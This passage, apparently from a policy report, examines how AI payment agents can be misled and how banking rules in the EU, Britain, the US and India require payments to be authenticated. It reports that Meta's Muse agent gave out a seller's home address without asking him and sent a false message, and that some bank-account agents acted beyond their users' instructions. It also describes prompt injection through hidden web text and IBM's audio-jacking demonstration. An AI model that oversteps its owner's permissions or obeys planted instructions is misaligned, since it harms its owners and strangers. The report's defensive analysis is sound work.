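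Sewani reports no victim or completed payment, so there is no evidence that anyone lost money to this page. The attack could have worked only on an agent that read the hidden comment, had access to a PayPal account, obeyed the instruction and could pay without asking its owner. Another of the ten examples tried to steer agents to a Stripe donation page, also with no reported victim.

The exact sum and steps may mean that the author intended the instruction for immediate use, as Sewani infers, but a prank or a researcher's test could be just as specific. Some of the other examples look more like jokes than crimes. One is a request for a poem about corn, and another appears under the label "AI funnies", which Sewani takes for a disguise.

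As Sewani points out, searching for stock phrases also finds articles that warn about injection. It misses attacks in ordinary language, so it would probably not have found the text that got past Bunq's filter. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google looked for injections in the same period, using a collection of two to three billion web pages a month. That collection left out social media, where the attack on Grok took place. Neither search could give a reliable count of attempts or losses.

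The two campaigns that Zscaler documented went further than the $5,000 page, because their hidden text reportedly led agents to make unauthorised payments. Shopping agents are therefore a more immediate target than banks' telephone agents.

### Personal agents inside bank accounts

In *Scoop*, an October article for Axios, Mills (2026) reported that large American banks had detected outside AI agents at work in customers' accounts. In most cases, the customers had given the agents permission and their own login details. Most banks forbid this and require people to log in themselves. Mills later told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), that many cases were simply customers giving a password to an agent the bank had not vetted.

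This incident isn't fraud. The customer chose the agent and knowingly gave away her real password, nobody impersonated her to steal from her, and Mills reports no stolen money. She may have broken her contract with the bank.

A correct password doesn't show what the customer consented to. She may have given an agent her login to find a forgotten subscription, but the login also lets it make payments. The bank sees only a valid session. Executives told Mills that they struggle to tell whether a customer authorised an agent, or whether she directed what it did in her account. One reason, according to speakers at a conference covered in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, is that banks designed their fraud and identity checks for people, not for software that uses a customer's own credentials.

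Some agents also appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Without hearing from the users, a bank can't easily distinguish an agent that exceeded its instructions from one following a broad request such as "sort out my bills". It also can't tell from the account alone whether a stranger's text misled the agent.

The evidence comes mostly from people Mills doesn't name, and the banks have said less publicly. People familiar with the decision said Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This doesn't necessarily contradict the report, since a bank might not call an agent rogue if the customer had let it in.

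Agents had also contacted banks' call centres, and these are the only recorded contacts in which an agent may have spoken to a bank. Mills doesn't say whether the agents spoke or typed, or whether any obtained information or changed an account. If they spoke, their voices were synthetic even though customers had sent them. A detector for cloned voices could correctly flag such a call as synthetic, but the bank might be wrong to infer fraud. A bank that wants to serve these customers will need another way for an agent to prove whom it represents.

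Most of the banks let outside agents view accounts but not act on them, or are moving towards this. View-only access would prevent a repeat of the unwanted actions, but not leaks of information.

### The buyer outside the house

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer was outside his house late at night. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted an offer, given the buyer Robb's address, arranged the pickup and, when the buyer arrived, messaged the buyer that Robb was there.

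Nobody tricked the agent. The buyer wanted a keyboard and asked where to collect it. He too was a victim of the false message. Robb lost no money, and the two men later made up. Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

Muse had permission to sell the keyboard, and a seller who agrees to a pickup has to give an address at some point, so an agent could reasonably infer that it was also allowed to share the address. Robb evidently disagreed, as most people would. He had told Muse what result he wanted but not which facts about him it could reveal, and Muse didn't ask. The message that he was at home was a different kind of failure, because it was false regardless of what he had permitted.

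A thief could have learned where the seller lived the same way, just by replying to an advertisement and agreeing on a price. Muse is supposed to check with its owner before sensitive actions, but giving out an address involves no payment and looks like a normal part of a sale, so a rule that covers only payments would not prevent it.

### What the lack of a bank case shows

In many publicly documented thefts, criminals used a cloned voice or face to deceive a person. The Philadelphia Fed describes a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates who approved a $35 million transfer after hearing a voice he mistook for that of an executive he knew. It also describes an employee in Hong Kong who paid after a video call with fake colleagues. The Fideuram fraud also deceived people, and National Trading Standards did not identify a bank's voice agent among the targets of the British direct-debit frauds.

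One explanation for the lack of a bank case is that there has been little to steal this way, since most of the assistants that banks have announced serve only customers who have already logged in. Criminals also do not need a new method while they can still deceive customers directly by phone.

But a theft could easily have happened without becoming public. Even Fideuram's large loss in February stayed private until September, when a newspaper reported it, citing unnamed sources. A bank that lost 5,000 pounds to a deceived voice agent could refund the customer without disclosing the theft.

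The customer might not know either. She would see a payment she didn't make, but she would have no recording of the call and no list of the agent's tool calls. The bank's staff might classify the case as identity theft and never examine why the agent accepted the caller. The Instagram thefts became known largely because the attackers defaced famous accounts and published a video, which someone quietly stealing from a bank would have no reason to do. Meta's notice in Maine concerned a breach of personal data affecting thousands of people, and a few fraudulent payments might never lead to such a notice.

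The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no thefts have happened. If one theft in 20 became public, independently of the others, the chance that none of 20 thefts had come out would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. For 60 thefts, it would be about 5%. The one-in-20 rate is invented, but unless disclosure is much more common than that, a dozen or so small thefts could have happened without any becoming public. The lack of reports is better evidence against hundreds of thefts, or against a very large one, which would be harder to hide because more people would know about it.

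Public catalogues of AI failures miss incidents that have been kept private. The AI Incident Database, for example, supports its entry on the Grok theft with press articles, and journalists can report only what someone has disclosed. Complaints may be a better source, because a customer who disputes a payment can bring out details that the bank would not have volunteered. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service publishes its decisions on complaints, including one on Santander's voice recognition.

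### The incidents side by side

The table leaves out controlled tests such as Blue41's two-cent payment to a Bunq account. "Known loss" means a reported loss, so an incident marked "none reported" may still have caused losses.

| Event | Channel | Power the agent held | Check that failed | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram takeovers, April to May 2026 | Text chat | Attaching an email address and resetting a password | Comparing the new address with the one on file | Up to 20,225 accounts; no confirmed sum of money |
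| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | Public posts on X | Transferring cryptocurrency | Confirming that the wallet's holder had ordered the payment | $150,000 to $200,000, most of it reportedly returned |
| Page requesting $5,000, 2026 | Hidden text on a website | Any payment power of a visiting agent | None known to have failed | None reported |
| Zscaler's two campaigns | Hidden text on websites | Making payments | Keeping a page's text apart from the owner's instructions | Unauthorised payments reported |
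| Personal agents in American bank accounts, reported October 2026 | Online banking; some contact with call centres, possibly by speech | Potentially anything the customer's login allowed | Telling the customer from her agent, and knowing what she had authorised | None reported |
| Muse and the keyboard, September 2026 | Text messages on Facebook Marketplace | Negotiating a sale and sharing the owner's details | Asking the owner before giving out his address | No money; a home address disclosed |

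## What banking rules require as authentication

European banks must normally obtain two independent proofs of identity before they carry out an electronic payment, including one that software has prepared. This requirement, called strong customer authentication (SCA), comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) and took effect in September 2019. Britain kept it after leaving the EU. The rules are older than voice agents that can pay, and it is sometimes unclear how they apply to an order spoken to software or to an agent that pays while its owner is asleep.

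The EU is about to move the rules into a new Payment Services Regulation (PSR), which will apply directly in every member state. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 17 April, contains the negotiators' final wording. Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's economic committee approved the deal in May by 50 votes to 2. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reported on 2 November that the full Parliament still had to vote, so the PSR was not yet law.

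Most of the PSR will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and its rules on checking payees' names will apply after 27 months, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026). If the EU published it in mid-January 2027, for example, banks would have to comply from about November 2028, and with the name checks from about May 2029. PSD2 applies in the meantime. The legislators decided not to change the SCA requirements substantially.

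### Two kinds of proof

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a bank must apply strong customer authentication (SCA) when a customer accesses her account online, starts an electronic payment, or does anything else through a remote channel that could lead to fraud. The Payment Services Regulation (PSR) keeps these triggers and adds examples of risky remote actions, including changing a password or contact details online, raising a spending limit, and creating a token that stands in for a payment card.

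Meta's support assistant let attackers into Instagram accounts with a code sent to their own email address. A European bank whose assistant did the same would have broken the rule on contact details. The rule on tokens would cover wallets such as OpenAI's, so in the EU a customer's bank would have to authenticate her when she added a card.

The law recognises three categories of proof. Knowledge is a secret such as a password, possession is an object that nobody else has, such as the customer's own phone, and inherence is a feature of the customer's person. The two proofs must normally come from different categories, so a password and a secret question are not enough together. They must also be independent, meaning that breaking one does not weaken the other. The table applies these definitions to what a caller could offer a bank's voice agent.

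| Proof | Category | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Passcode typed on the phone's keypad | Knowledge | A thief may have tricked the customer into revealing it |
| Date of birth or address | Hard to count as knowledge | Other people know it too |
| Voice match | Inherence | A clone can pass |
| Code sent to the customer's phone | Possession | The customer may read it to a thief |
| Caller's displayed number | Hard to count as possession | Callers can falsify it |
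| Approval in the bank's app with a fingerprint | Possession and inherence | The customer needs a suitable device |

Making two checks independent is harder than it looks from the table. Suppose a thief has a one-in-ten chance of passing the voice check and a one-in-ten chance of knowing the passcode. If the two are unrelated, he passes both checks once in 100 attempts. If he gets the voice sample and the passcode from the same fraudulent phone call, he could pass both as often as once in ten attempts. The criminals who posed as survey-takers in Britain collected voices and personal details together.

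A voice counts as something the customer is. The PSR's explanatory notes describe inherence as covering physical properties of the body and the behaviour it produces, and the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical standards for SCA, listed voice recognition as an acceptable form in a 2019 opinion. But the standards require a very low probability that the check will accept somebody else as the payer. A bank would struggle to show this if voice clones could fool its system as often as they fooled the one Hong and colleagues tested.

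The PSR will also let a bank use two proofs from the inherence category if it can show its regulator that they are fully independent and highly secure. A face scan and a fingerprint might qualify, but a customer's voice and speaking rhythm shouldn't, because a good clone copies both from the same recording. A bank might still want to combine those two, since an agent could measure both during an ordinary call. The EBA must issue guidelines on this within 18 months of the PSR's entry into force.

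If another company supplies and verifies one of the proofs, the bank will need an outsourcing agreement with that company. This requirement would apply to a supplier of speaker verification, and probably also to a wallet company that scans the customer's face on the bank's behalf.

### Tying a code to one payment

For payments made over the internet, authentication must include two proofs of identity and produce a code that works for only one amount and one payee. Tying the code to the payment in this way is called dynamic linking. The bank must show the customer the amount and payee when she approves the payment, and changing either one makes the code invalid.

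One common method uses a secret key stored on the customer's phone. The app combines the key with details of the payment to calculate the code:

code = f(key, amount, payee's account, one-off number)

Nobody can work out the result of the function *f* without the key. The one-off number stops a thief from reusing an old code.

Suppose a customer approves 200 euros to Anna, and her app produces the code 481 926. An attacker then replaces Anna's account number with his own. The bank recalculates the code from the altered order and gets 730 155, which doesn't match, so it rejects the payment. It would also reject the payment if he changed the amount to 2,000 euros. With a six-digit code, an altered payment has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the same code.

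This protects against changes after the customer has approved the payment. It doesn't help if a false invoice has already led her agent to put the thief's account in the order, because the app will then produce a valid code for paying the thief. She can stop the payment only by noticing that the payee is wrong. Approval at login can't replace this step, because the agent has not yet chosen a payee or an amount.

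Dynamic linking therefore makes it hard for an agent to shop on its own, because the agent can't obtain a code before it knows the seller and the price. But the customer doesn't need to approve every payment separately, since the technical standards allow one code for a batch of payments, tied to the total and the specified payees. An agent could collect a month's bills and ask the customer to approve them together, though a false bill would be easier to miss in a long list.

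### When a phone order is electronic

Strong customer authentication (SCA) applies to electronic payments, and European law has long treated orders by post or telephone separately. Under PSD2, a customer could pay a hotel by reading out her card number over the phone, without SCA. Lawmakers presumably assumed a person would take the call, and it is unclear whether the exemption still applies if a voice agent does.

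Countries and companies have interpreted the exemption differently, so the legislators added a definition to the PSR. The definition covers payments that the customer orders by "modalities other than the use of electronic platforms or devices", and gives telephone orders as an example. According to the explanatory notes, only the placing of the order has to be non-digital, so the bank can authenticate and execute it electronically.

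A bank could argue that a call to its voice agent is still a telephone order. The customer uses the same phone and says the same words as she would with a clerk, and she may not know she is talking to software. The agent may also pass her to a clerk partway through the call. It would be odd if the law treated her order differently depending on whether a clerk or software answered.

The better argument is that a telephone order given to a voice agent is electronic. The exemption can't exclude every order that uses electronics, because a telephone is an electronic device and no telephone order would qualify. The most natural distinction left is whether a person or a machine takes the order, and a customer who speaks to a voice agent gives her order directly to an electronic platform. The legislators also wanted to stop companies from relying on exemptions without justification. If these orders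 were exempt, a bank could avoid SCA just by putting a voice agent in front of its payment system.

Neither reading is certain, because a court could decide that the relevant distinction is between speech and digital data. The EBA has to write new technical standards within a year of the PSR's entry into force and could settle the question in them. Until somebody settles it, a bank that relies on the exemption takes a legal risk as well as a security risk.

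Whether the call counts as a telephone order or an electronic order affects what a thief needs. For a telephone order, the customer's bank must still make checks that allow "a form of authentication", but it doesn't need two independent proofs. The bank might argue that a voice match is enough, and then a thief would need only a clone of the customer's voice. For an electronic order, the thief would also need to defeat a second proof.

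Even under the stricter reading, an order spoken to software over an ordinary phone line might require two proofs but no code tied to the amount and payee. The PSR defines remote initiation as placing an order over the internet, and the explanatory notes connect dynamic linking, which requires such a code, to orders placed this way. PSD2's definition is wider and includes any device that people can use to communicate at a distance. An order spoken to an assistant inside a banking app raises none of these difficulties, because the app sends it over the internet.

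The telephone exemption also applies only to payments. A caller who asks the agent to change her phone number isn't ordering a payment, and most people would call the telephone a remote channel. The PSR's examples mention changing contact details "online", but its general rule covers any remote action that could lead to fraud. A bank might therefore be allowed to accept a payment by phone without SCA but need SCA to change a phone number. The stricter treatment fits the greater harm that changing a number can cause.

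### Other protections in the PSR

The PSR will require banks to check the payee's name for every credit transfer, extending a rule that already covers euro transfers. The customer's bank compares the name she gave with the name on the receiving account and warns her if they differ. If the names almost match, it shows her the name on the account. This check would catch many invoices that name a genuine supplier but give a thief's account number. But the bank must still let her go ahead after a warning, so a deceived agent that handled the warning itself might ignore it.

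Businesses that send payments through automated channels can agree to looser terms that let their bank execute a payment without further input if the names match or almost match, or if the name check fails for technical reasons. A company that let its agent pay on these terms might send money to an account with a nearly matching name without any employee seeing the difference.

Customers will also gain the right to set a maximum for each payment or for a period, with different limits for different ways of paying. The bank can't change a limit on its own and must refuse an order that exceeds it. If a customer raises her limit remotely, the bank must apply SCA, notify her immediately and wait four hours before the higher limit takes effect. She can opt out of the delay, but the opt-out also takes four hours. A similar delay will apply when somebody activates the bank's app on a new phone. The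 theft from Grok's wallet followed a change to what the wallet could transfer, so notice and a delay might have prevented it.

Banks will have to check payments for signs of fraud before executing them, in real time for instant transfers. The recipient's bank must do its own checks before it releases the money. Both will have to share information about suspected fraud with other banks. Much of this monitoring relies on spotting behaviour that is unusual for the customer, which may become harder when people start using agents. A customer who used to pay her bills on Friday evenings might have an agent that pays them at three in the morning. The bank could then block honest payments or start ignoring what used to be a warning sign.

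Two further rules limit how far a bank can automate its phone line. The bank must provide free human support during business hours for customers who report a stolen card or ask to unblock one, so it can't offer only a voice agent for these calls. It also can't make SCA depend on a smartphone, unless the customer has agreed to use the service only through an app. A phone agent that sent every caller to the app for approval would need an alternative for people without a smartphone.

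### Paying without a new approval

Under European law, a customer's consent can cover a series of payments and take any form she and her bank agree on, so spoken consent can be valid. But the bank must normally apply strong customer authentication (SCA) to each payment order. Under the PSR, a payment order can come from the customer or from somebody acting on her behalf, which suggests that an order from her agent counts as hers and requires SCA too. Her broad permission for the agent to "pay my bills" doesn't remove that requirement.

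A customer can't safely meet the authentication requirement by giving the agent her password. She has a duty to take reasonable steps to protect her credentials, and a password that the agent's provider can use is no longer something only she knows. Even if authentication succeeds, the bank can't treat that alone as proof that she agreed to the payment.

The rules include exemptions that banks may choose to use. The table lists the main ones for remote payments under the current technical standards, and what a thief could gain by deceiving an agent that relied on them.

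| Payment exempt from SCA | Possible gain from a deceived agent |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 euros, until the total reaches 100 euros or the customer has made five payments | At most 150 euros before the bank asks again |
| Any amount to a payee on the customer's trusted list | Usually nothing, unless the thief controls a listed account |
| Repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee | Usually nothing, for the same reason |
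| Transfers between the customer's own accounts at one bank | Nothing directly |
| Up to 500 euros if the provider's analysis finds a low risk and its fraud rate is low enough | Up to 500 euros per payment |

The figure of 150 euros holds only if the bank counts payments rather than adding up their amounts. A customer must pass SCA to add a payee to her trusted list or to set up a repeated payment, so an agent can't use either exemption to pay a stranger. The exemption for low-risk payments depends more on the bank's judgement, and a payment that a deceived agent sends from the customer's usual phone may look low-risk.

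The PSR keeps exemptions but leaves the details to the EBA, which can consider the risk, the amount, whether the payment recurs, the channel and whether the payer is a consumer. An exemption for agents within strict limits therefore seems possible, though the EBA has no instruction to create one.

Another route is a merchant-initiated transaction, in which the customer gives a company a mandate to collect payments, such as variable monthly electricity bills. The bank must apply SCA if it takes part in setting up the mandate remotely, but not each time the company collects. This works well for a supplier the customer already knows but badly for a personal agent, because the agent works for the customer and the mandate belongs to the company that receives the money.

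A payment counts as merchant-initiated only if the shop can start it without a specific action by the payer. An agent that chooses a product and tells the shop to charge the customer's saved card has probably taken that action for her. A shop might still try to classify such purchases as merchant-initiated. If regulators accepted this, most purchases by agents would no longer require strong customer authentication (SCA).

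The PSR adds a similar arrangement for bank transfers. The customer's bank may make recurring transfers without new approval if four conditions are met:

- The company receiving the money requests each transfer.
- Its agreement with the customer covers how often she pays and how much, including when the amount can change.
- The customer has told her bank to make these transfers and has passed SCA in doing so.
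- She doesn't need to take any further action to start them.

This arrangement becomes available as soon as the PSR enters into force, 21 months before most of the other rules apply. Like the card mandate, it helps an agent pay known companies but not a new seller it finds. This limit is inconvenient for shoppers, but it also prevents a fraudster from using a false invoice to get a new account paid under an old mandate.

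### Britain's planned changes

Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 require SCA in the same three cases as PSD2, and the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), maintains the technical standards. British banks have exemptions like those in the table above. For example, transfers into Starling's Spaces are among the easiest payments to exempt.

The government plans to remove the SCA requirements from legislation so that the FCA can write its own. The Treasury explains in its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) that the technical standards reduced fraud but also made paying more cumbersome. It wants rules based more on outcomes. Such rules might require a bank to keep fraud low without specifying two proofs for each payment, which would give banks more freedom to accept agents. Customers and courts would also have a less definite test of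 whether a bank had done enough.

The consultation ran from July to October 2026. The Treasury wants Britain to lead the world in "agentic payments", in which AI agents make purchases on behalf of people or companies, but it acknowledges that the current regulations predate AI and may not fit. It asks how the regulations should change, and specifically whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. It doesn't propose an answer or distinguish between an agent that drafts a payment for approval and one that completes it, although the two need quite different rules.

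The Treasury's separate plan for a right of access for variable recurring payments may matter more. In these payments, a customer authorises a payment provider once, and the provider then makes a series of payments of different sizes. Under one version of the plan, a bank would have to accept a payment mandate from an authorised provider. Commercial payments of this type began in 2026.

The proposal has nothing to do with AI, but it suits agents better than the EU's new arrangement because the provider that starts the payments can work for the customer instead of the company being paid. The company that runs the customer's agent could be that provider if it had the necessary licence. The risk of theft would depend largely on whether the mandate had to name the payees. A mandate to pay three named suppliers up to 300 pounds a month would give a thief few opportunities, but if it allowed any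 payee, a deceived agent could send the thief the whole 300 pounds each month until somebody noticed.

### Guidance in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of SCA. The main document is *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, guidance that the federal banking agencies issued jointly in August 2021. Under the guidance, each bank should assess its own risks and use several layers of security. Where a single proof of identity would be inadequate, the bank should use multifactor authentication or controls of equivalent strength. The guidance doesn't require a code tied to the amount and payee.

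The agencies' guidance also covers call centres and help desks, since an attacker who can't log in may persuade an employee to reset a password. The agencies expect banks to consider this risk and verify callers reliably. The guidance was written with human staff in mind, but its reasoning applies at least as well to a voice agent that can reset access. The guidance applies to employees, outside companies and communication between computer systems as well as customers, so its general approach covers a personal agent that connects to a bank, even though it doesn't mention one.

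The approach has remained general as agents have spread. Qasim's *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission* describes federal supervisors as applying broad, principles-based frameworks to AI, including AI agents. Qasim examines banks for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas but writes in a personal capacity. The Federal Reserve Board released resources on advanced AI and cybersecurity in September 2026. In Qasim's summary, banks are expected to pair innovation with governance, controls, testing and accountability.

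An American bank can therefore decide whether a customer must approve each payment her agent makes. This helps explain why banks there have reacted so differently to outside agents. This freedom also makes new designs easier to try, but customers can't assume that two banks offer the same protection.

### India's rules and voice payments

India's rules are closer to Europe's. The Reserve Bank of India's September 2025 directions on authentication, most of which took effect on 1 April 2026, require at least two different factors for digital payments within the country, unless an exemption applies. The factors come from the same three categories as in Europe, and breaking one must not affect the reliability of the other. At least one factor must also be unique to the transaction, except when the customer uses a physical card in person. This is looser than dynamic linking, which ties authentication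 to the amount and the payee.

India also has more experience with spoken payments than most countries. Its instant payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), has offered payments by automated phone call since 2022, mainly for people without smartphones. In 2023 its operator, the National Payments Corporation of India, introduced Hello! UPI, which lets customers order payments by voice in an app.

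Both services require more than a spoken order to complete a payment. The customer normally enters a PIN on her phone, and the system also checks that the phone is the one linked to her account. A fraudster with only a cloned voice could therefore place an order but not approve it. These checks also avoid the European argument about telephone orders, because the customer has to supply the same proof whether a person, a menu or a language model takes her order.

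Some payments don't need a PIN each time. UPI Lite lets customers pay up to 1,000 rupees (about 10 euros) at a time from a balance they have set aside. For recurring payments, the customer approves a mandate with an additional factor at the start. Later payments need no further approval if they are up to 15,000 rupees, or up to 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills. The customer must receive a notice at least 24 hours before each payment, which gives her time to stop a wrong one.

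UPI also lets a customer reserve a sum for one merchant, who can collect it in several payments. She enters her PIN when she reserves the money. An agent could then place several orders with that merchant without asking her again, but a hidden instruction on another website couldn't redirect the reserved money to that site.

### May an agent complete a payment alone?

The table shows whether each rule allows an agent to complete a payment without a new action by the customer, such as entering a PIN or approving the payment in an app.

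| Place | Is a fresh act normally required? | Main ways to pay without one |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, for each electronic payment or approved batch | Exemptions, mandates held by the company being paid and, once the PSR is in force, recurring transfers at a company's request |
| Britain | Yes, until the FCA changes the rules | Similar exemptions and mandates, and variable recurring payments |
| United States | There is no general rule | Whatever the bank permits after assessing the risk |
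| India | Yes, for most digital payments | Small payments, recurring mandates below set limits, and money reserved for one merchant |

Suppose a customer tells her agent to find the cheapest suitable boiler and buy it for up to 1,500 euros. An American bank could let the agent choose the seller and pay, if the bank's controls allowed this. In the EU, the customer would almost certainly have to approve the payment after the agent had chosen, because the amount is above the limits for small and low-risk payments and the seller is unlikely to be on her trusted list. The Indian rules would have much the same result. In Britain, the answer could change if the new mandates don't have to name the payees.

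The arrangement Visa and OpenAI described in June, which replaces a checkout for each purchase with spending caps and merchant restrictions, is therefore easiest to introduce in the United States. In Europe it would work for small purchases and familiar companies, but customers would still have to approve large payments to sellers they had never used. Fake shops would try to obtain this kind of payment, so the approval step comes when customers most need it, though it only helps if they read what they are approving.

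## How a payment should be confirmed

A good confirmation must establish that the right person is approving the payment, that she sees the true payee and amount, and that the bank then executes exactly the payment she approved. Dynamic linking, which European law requires for internet payments, addresses the last two requirements, but it can't verify that the payee on her screen is the one she meant to pay.

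Suppose Maria owes her builder 4,000 pounds. She has paid him before, to an account ending in 4417. A fraudster has emailed her an invoice in the builder's name, but with the fraudster's account number, which ends in 9082. Maria hasn't opened the invoice, but her agent has. When she tells the agent to pay the builder, it prepares a transfer to the account ending in 9082. An identity check alone won't stop the payment, because Maria is the real customer and wants to pay her builder.

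### Confirming within the conversation

A spoken "yes" is the easiest confirmation to build. The agent asks Maria whether it should pay the builder, and she agrees. She hears no account number, so she has no reason to object. The "yes" could also have come from a cloned voice or another person in the room, and nothing connects it to a particular payment order.

It helps if the agent reads the details back, as in "4,000 pounds to the builder, account ending 9082." But Maria would notice the wrong account only if she remembered that the builder's ends in 4417, and few people know such numbers by heart. A hidden instruction in the invoice could also make the model read out the old number while it pays the new one. A bank can prevent that mismatch by having ordinary software, instead of the model, compose the readback from the payment order.

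That precaution doesn't help if somebody controls the line. Chenta Lee's *Audio-jacking*, published by IBM in February 2024, describes a demonstration of such an attack. A program sat between two people on a live call and listened for a bank account number. When one of them gave a number, the program replaced it with another, spoken in a clone of that person's voice. It passed on the rest of the conversation unchanged. The substitute account didn't exist, so no money moved.

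An attacker would first need malware on a victim's phone or control of an internet calling service, according to Axios' *IBM researchers use AI voices to hijack phone calls*. The program was slow, so Lee covered the delays with filler phrases about looking up the number. Faster models and hardware have since made the delays less of an obstacle.

The same method would defeat a readback if the program altered both directions of the call. Suppose Maria reads 4417 from an old invoice, and the program changes it to 9082 before it reaches the bank. The bank's agent reads back 9082, and the program changes it to 4417 before it reaches Maria. She hears the number she gave and says yes, which the bank takes as confirmation of 9082.

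Lee recommends paraphrasing and repeating important details on a suspicious call. Axios reported that this would trip up the chatbots, but Lee also found that the model understood what "it" meant when one person on a call asked the other to "repeat it". Repeating details on the same call was therefore already a doubtful defence in 2024, and it is probably weaker now.

A code that Maria reads aloud gives some evidence that she has her phone. If the text message contains only six digits, she learns nothing about the payee. If it also gives the amount and the payee's account ending in 9082, she has a chance to notice that either is wrong. The bank can also calculate the code so that it works only for that payment. This is much better than a bare code, although a fraudster on the phone may persuade her to ignore everything except the digits.

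### Confirming through another channel

Out-of-band confirmation means approval through a channel separate from the conversation. For example, the bank could end the call, ring Maria on the number it has on file, and have ordinary software read out the order. This bypasses a misled agent or a tampered calling service, but it doesn't protect against malware on her phone or a thief who has taken over her number. Maria still has to recognise that 9082 is wrong.

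Maria could confirm the new account number by calling the builder, provided she used a phone number she already had and not the one on the invoice. He knows his own account number, while Maria and her bank can only compare the new one with their records. Banks' confirmations check what the customer wants, not whether the payee is genuine.

Approval in the bank's app works better than approval by phone call because the screen can show the full payment order and the bank can tie the approval to that order. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, must generate the screen from the order the bank is about to execute. If the agent writes the description, Maria may see only "final payment to builder" and no detail that would worry her.

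The agent also mustn't be able to approve the payment itself. If an assistant like the one on the Doubao smartphone opens the banking app and presses the confirm button, it is approving a payment that it set up. Requiring a fingerprint or PIN keeps Maria involved, as long as the agent can't supply either.

The strongest proof of a person's identity is a signature from a passkey or a hardware device. A passkey is a secret key, stored on a phone or security key, that signs requests from only one website or app, so a fake website can't collect a signature that the real bank would accept. For the signature to confirm a payment, the bank has to include the payee and amount in the data that the key signs.

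A small security key usually has no screen, so Maria must trust the computer in front of her. Malware on it could display 4417 while she signs an order for 9082. A device with its own screen avoids this. Some British banks have issued card readers on which customers type the amount and the payee's account number to produce a code. If Maria copied the number from the builder's old invoice, the code wouldn't match the fraudulent order and the bank would reject it, but the payment would go through if she copied the number from the false invoice.

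| Design | Right person approves | Customer sees or hears the true details | Bank executes exactly that | Would Maria notice the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken "yes" | Weak evidence | No | No | No |
| Agent's readback | Weak evidence | Only if the model and line are reliable | Not assured | Only if she knows the right number |
| Code read aloud | Fair evidence, unless a thief obtains the code | Only if the message states them | Only if the code depends on them | Only if she reads the message and knows the number |
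| Call back to a known number | Good evidence, unless a thief controls the number | Yes, if ordinary software reads the order and the phone is sound | Yes, if the bank locks the order first | Only if she knows the number or hears a warning |
| Approval in the bank's app | Good evidence with a PIN or fingerprint | Yes, unless the phone is compromised | Yes, if the bank ties the approval to the order | Perhaps, and more likely with a name warning |
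| Passkey or hardware signature | Very good evidence | Only on a display she can trust | Yes, if the signature covers the details | As for the app |

### What the payee's name adds

None of these designs reliably reveals the change by itself, because Maria has to know something that isn't on the screen. Checking the payee's name gives her part of that information without relying on the agent or the invoice. Her bank asks the receiving bank who holds the account ending in 9082, and learns that it is R. Cole, not the builder's firm.

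The warning must reach Maria as well as her agent, because the agent might believe a claim in an invoice that the builder now uses his accountant's account. If Maria sees the mismatch in the app or hears about it in a callback, she has a reason to stop that she can understand. The bank could also tell her, from its own records, that her last payment to this builder went to a different account.

A fraudster can defeat the name check by opening an account in a company name close to the builder's. The check also flags many honest firms, because they trade under a name that differs from the one on their account. Customers who often see these harmless mismatches learn to ignore the warnings.

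### Signed mandates for one purchase

When a customer's bank runs the voice agent, it can ask her directly whether she approves a payment. A personal agent deals with shops and payment companies that don't know its owner, so they need evidence of what she approved, such as a signed mandate.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for such mandates, in September 2025. It has since handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The designers consider prompt injection infeasible to prevent, so the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires companies to treat every agent as a potential attacker.

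AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification released in April 2026, uses two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate is for the merchant and covers what the customer is buying. The payment mandate is for the payment companies and covers the payee, the amount and the card or other means of payment. When the customer is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout listing the goods and the price.
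2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must not use a language model.
3. The customer reads the details and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then has both mandates signed.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and issues a token that stands in for the card.
5. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token is for this purchase. Both return signed receipts.

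A hash, a short number calculated from a document, links the two mandates:

h = SHA-256(signed checkout)

Each mandate contains *h*, the hash of the checkout. Changing one character in the checkout gives a completely different hash, so if somebody raises the price from 199 to 1,990 dollars after approval, the hash the merchant calculates no longer matches the one in the mandate. For the same reason, a thief who steals a payment mandate can't use it for another basket.

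| Signed item | Who signs | Who checks it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | The merchant compares its hash with the one in the checkout mandate |
| Checkout mandate for one purchase | Customer's key, or the company that provides the agent | The merchant checks the signature and that the basket is unchanged |
| Payment mandate for one purchase | Customer's key, or the company that provides the agent | The credential provider and card network check the signature, and the payment processor checks the link to the purchase |
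| Standing mandate | Customer's key, or the company that provides the agent | The merchant and payment companies check that the later purchase meets its conditions |
| Mandates for a purchase made under a standing one | Agent's key | The same companies check that the customer's mandate named this key |
| Receipts | Merchant and payment processor | Anyone settling a dispute can match them to the mandates |

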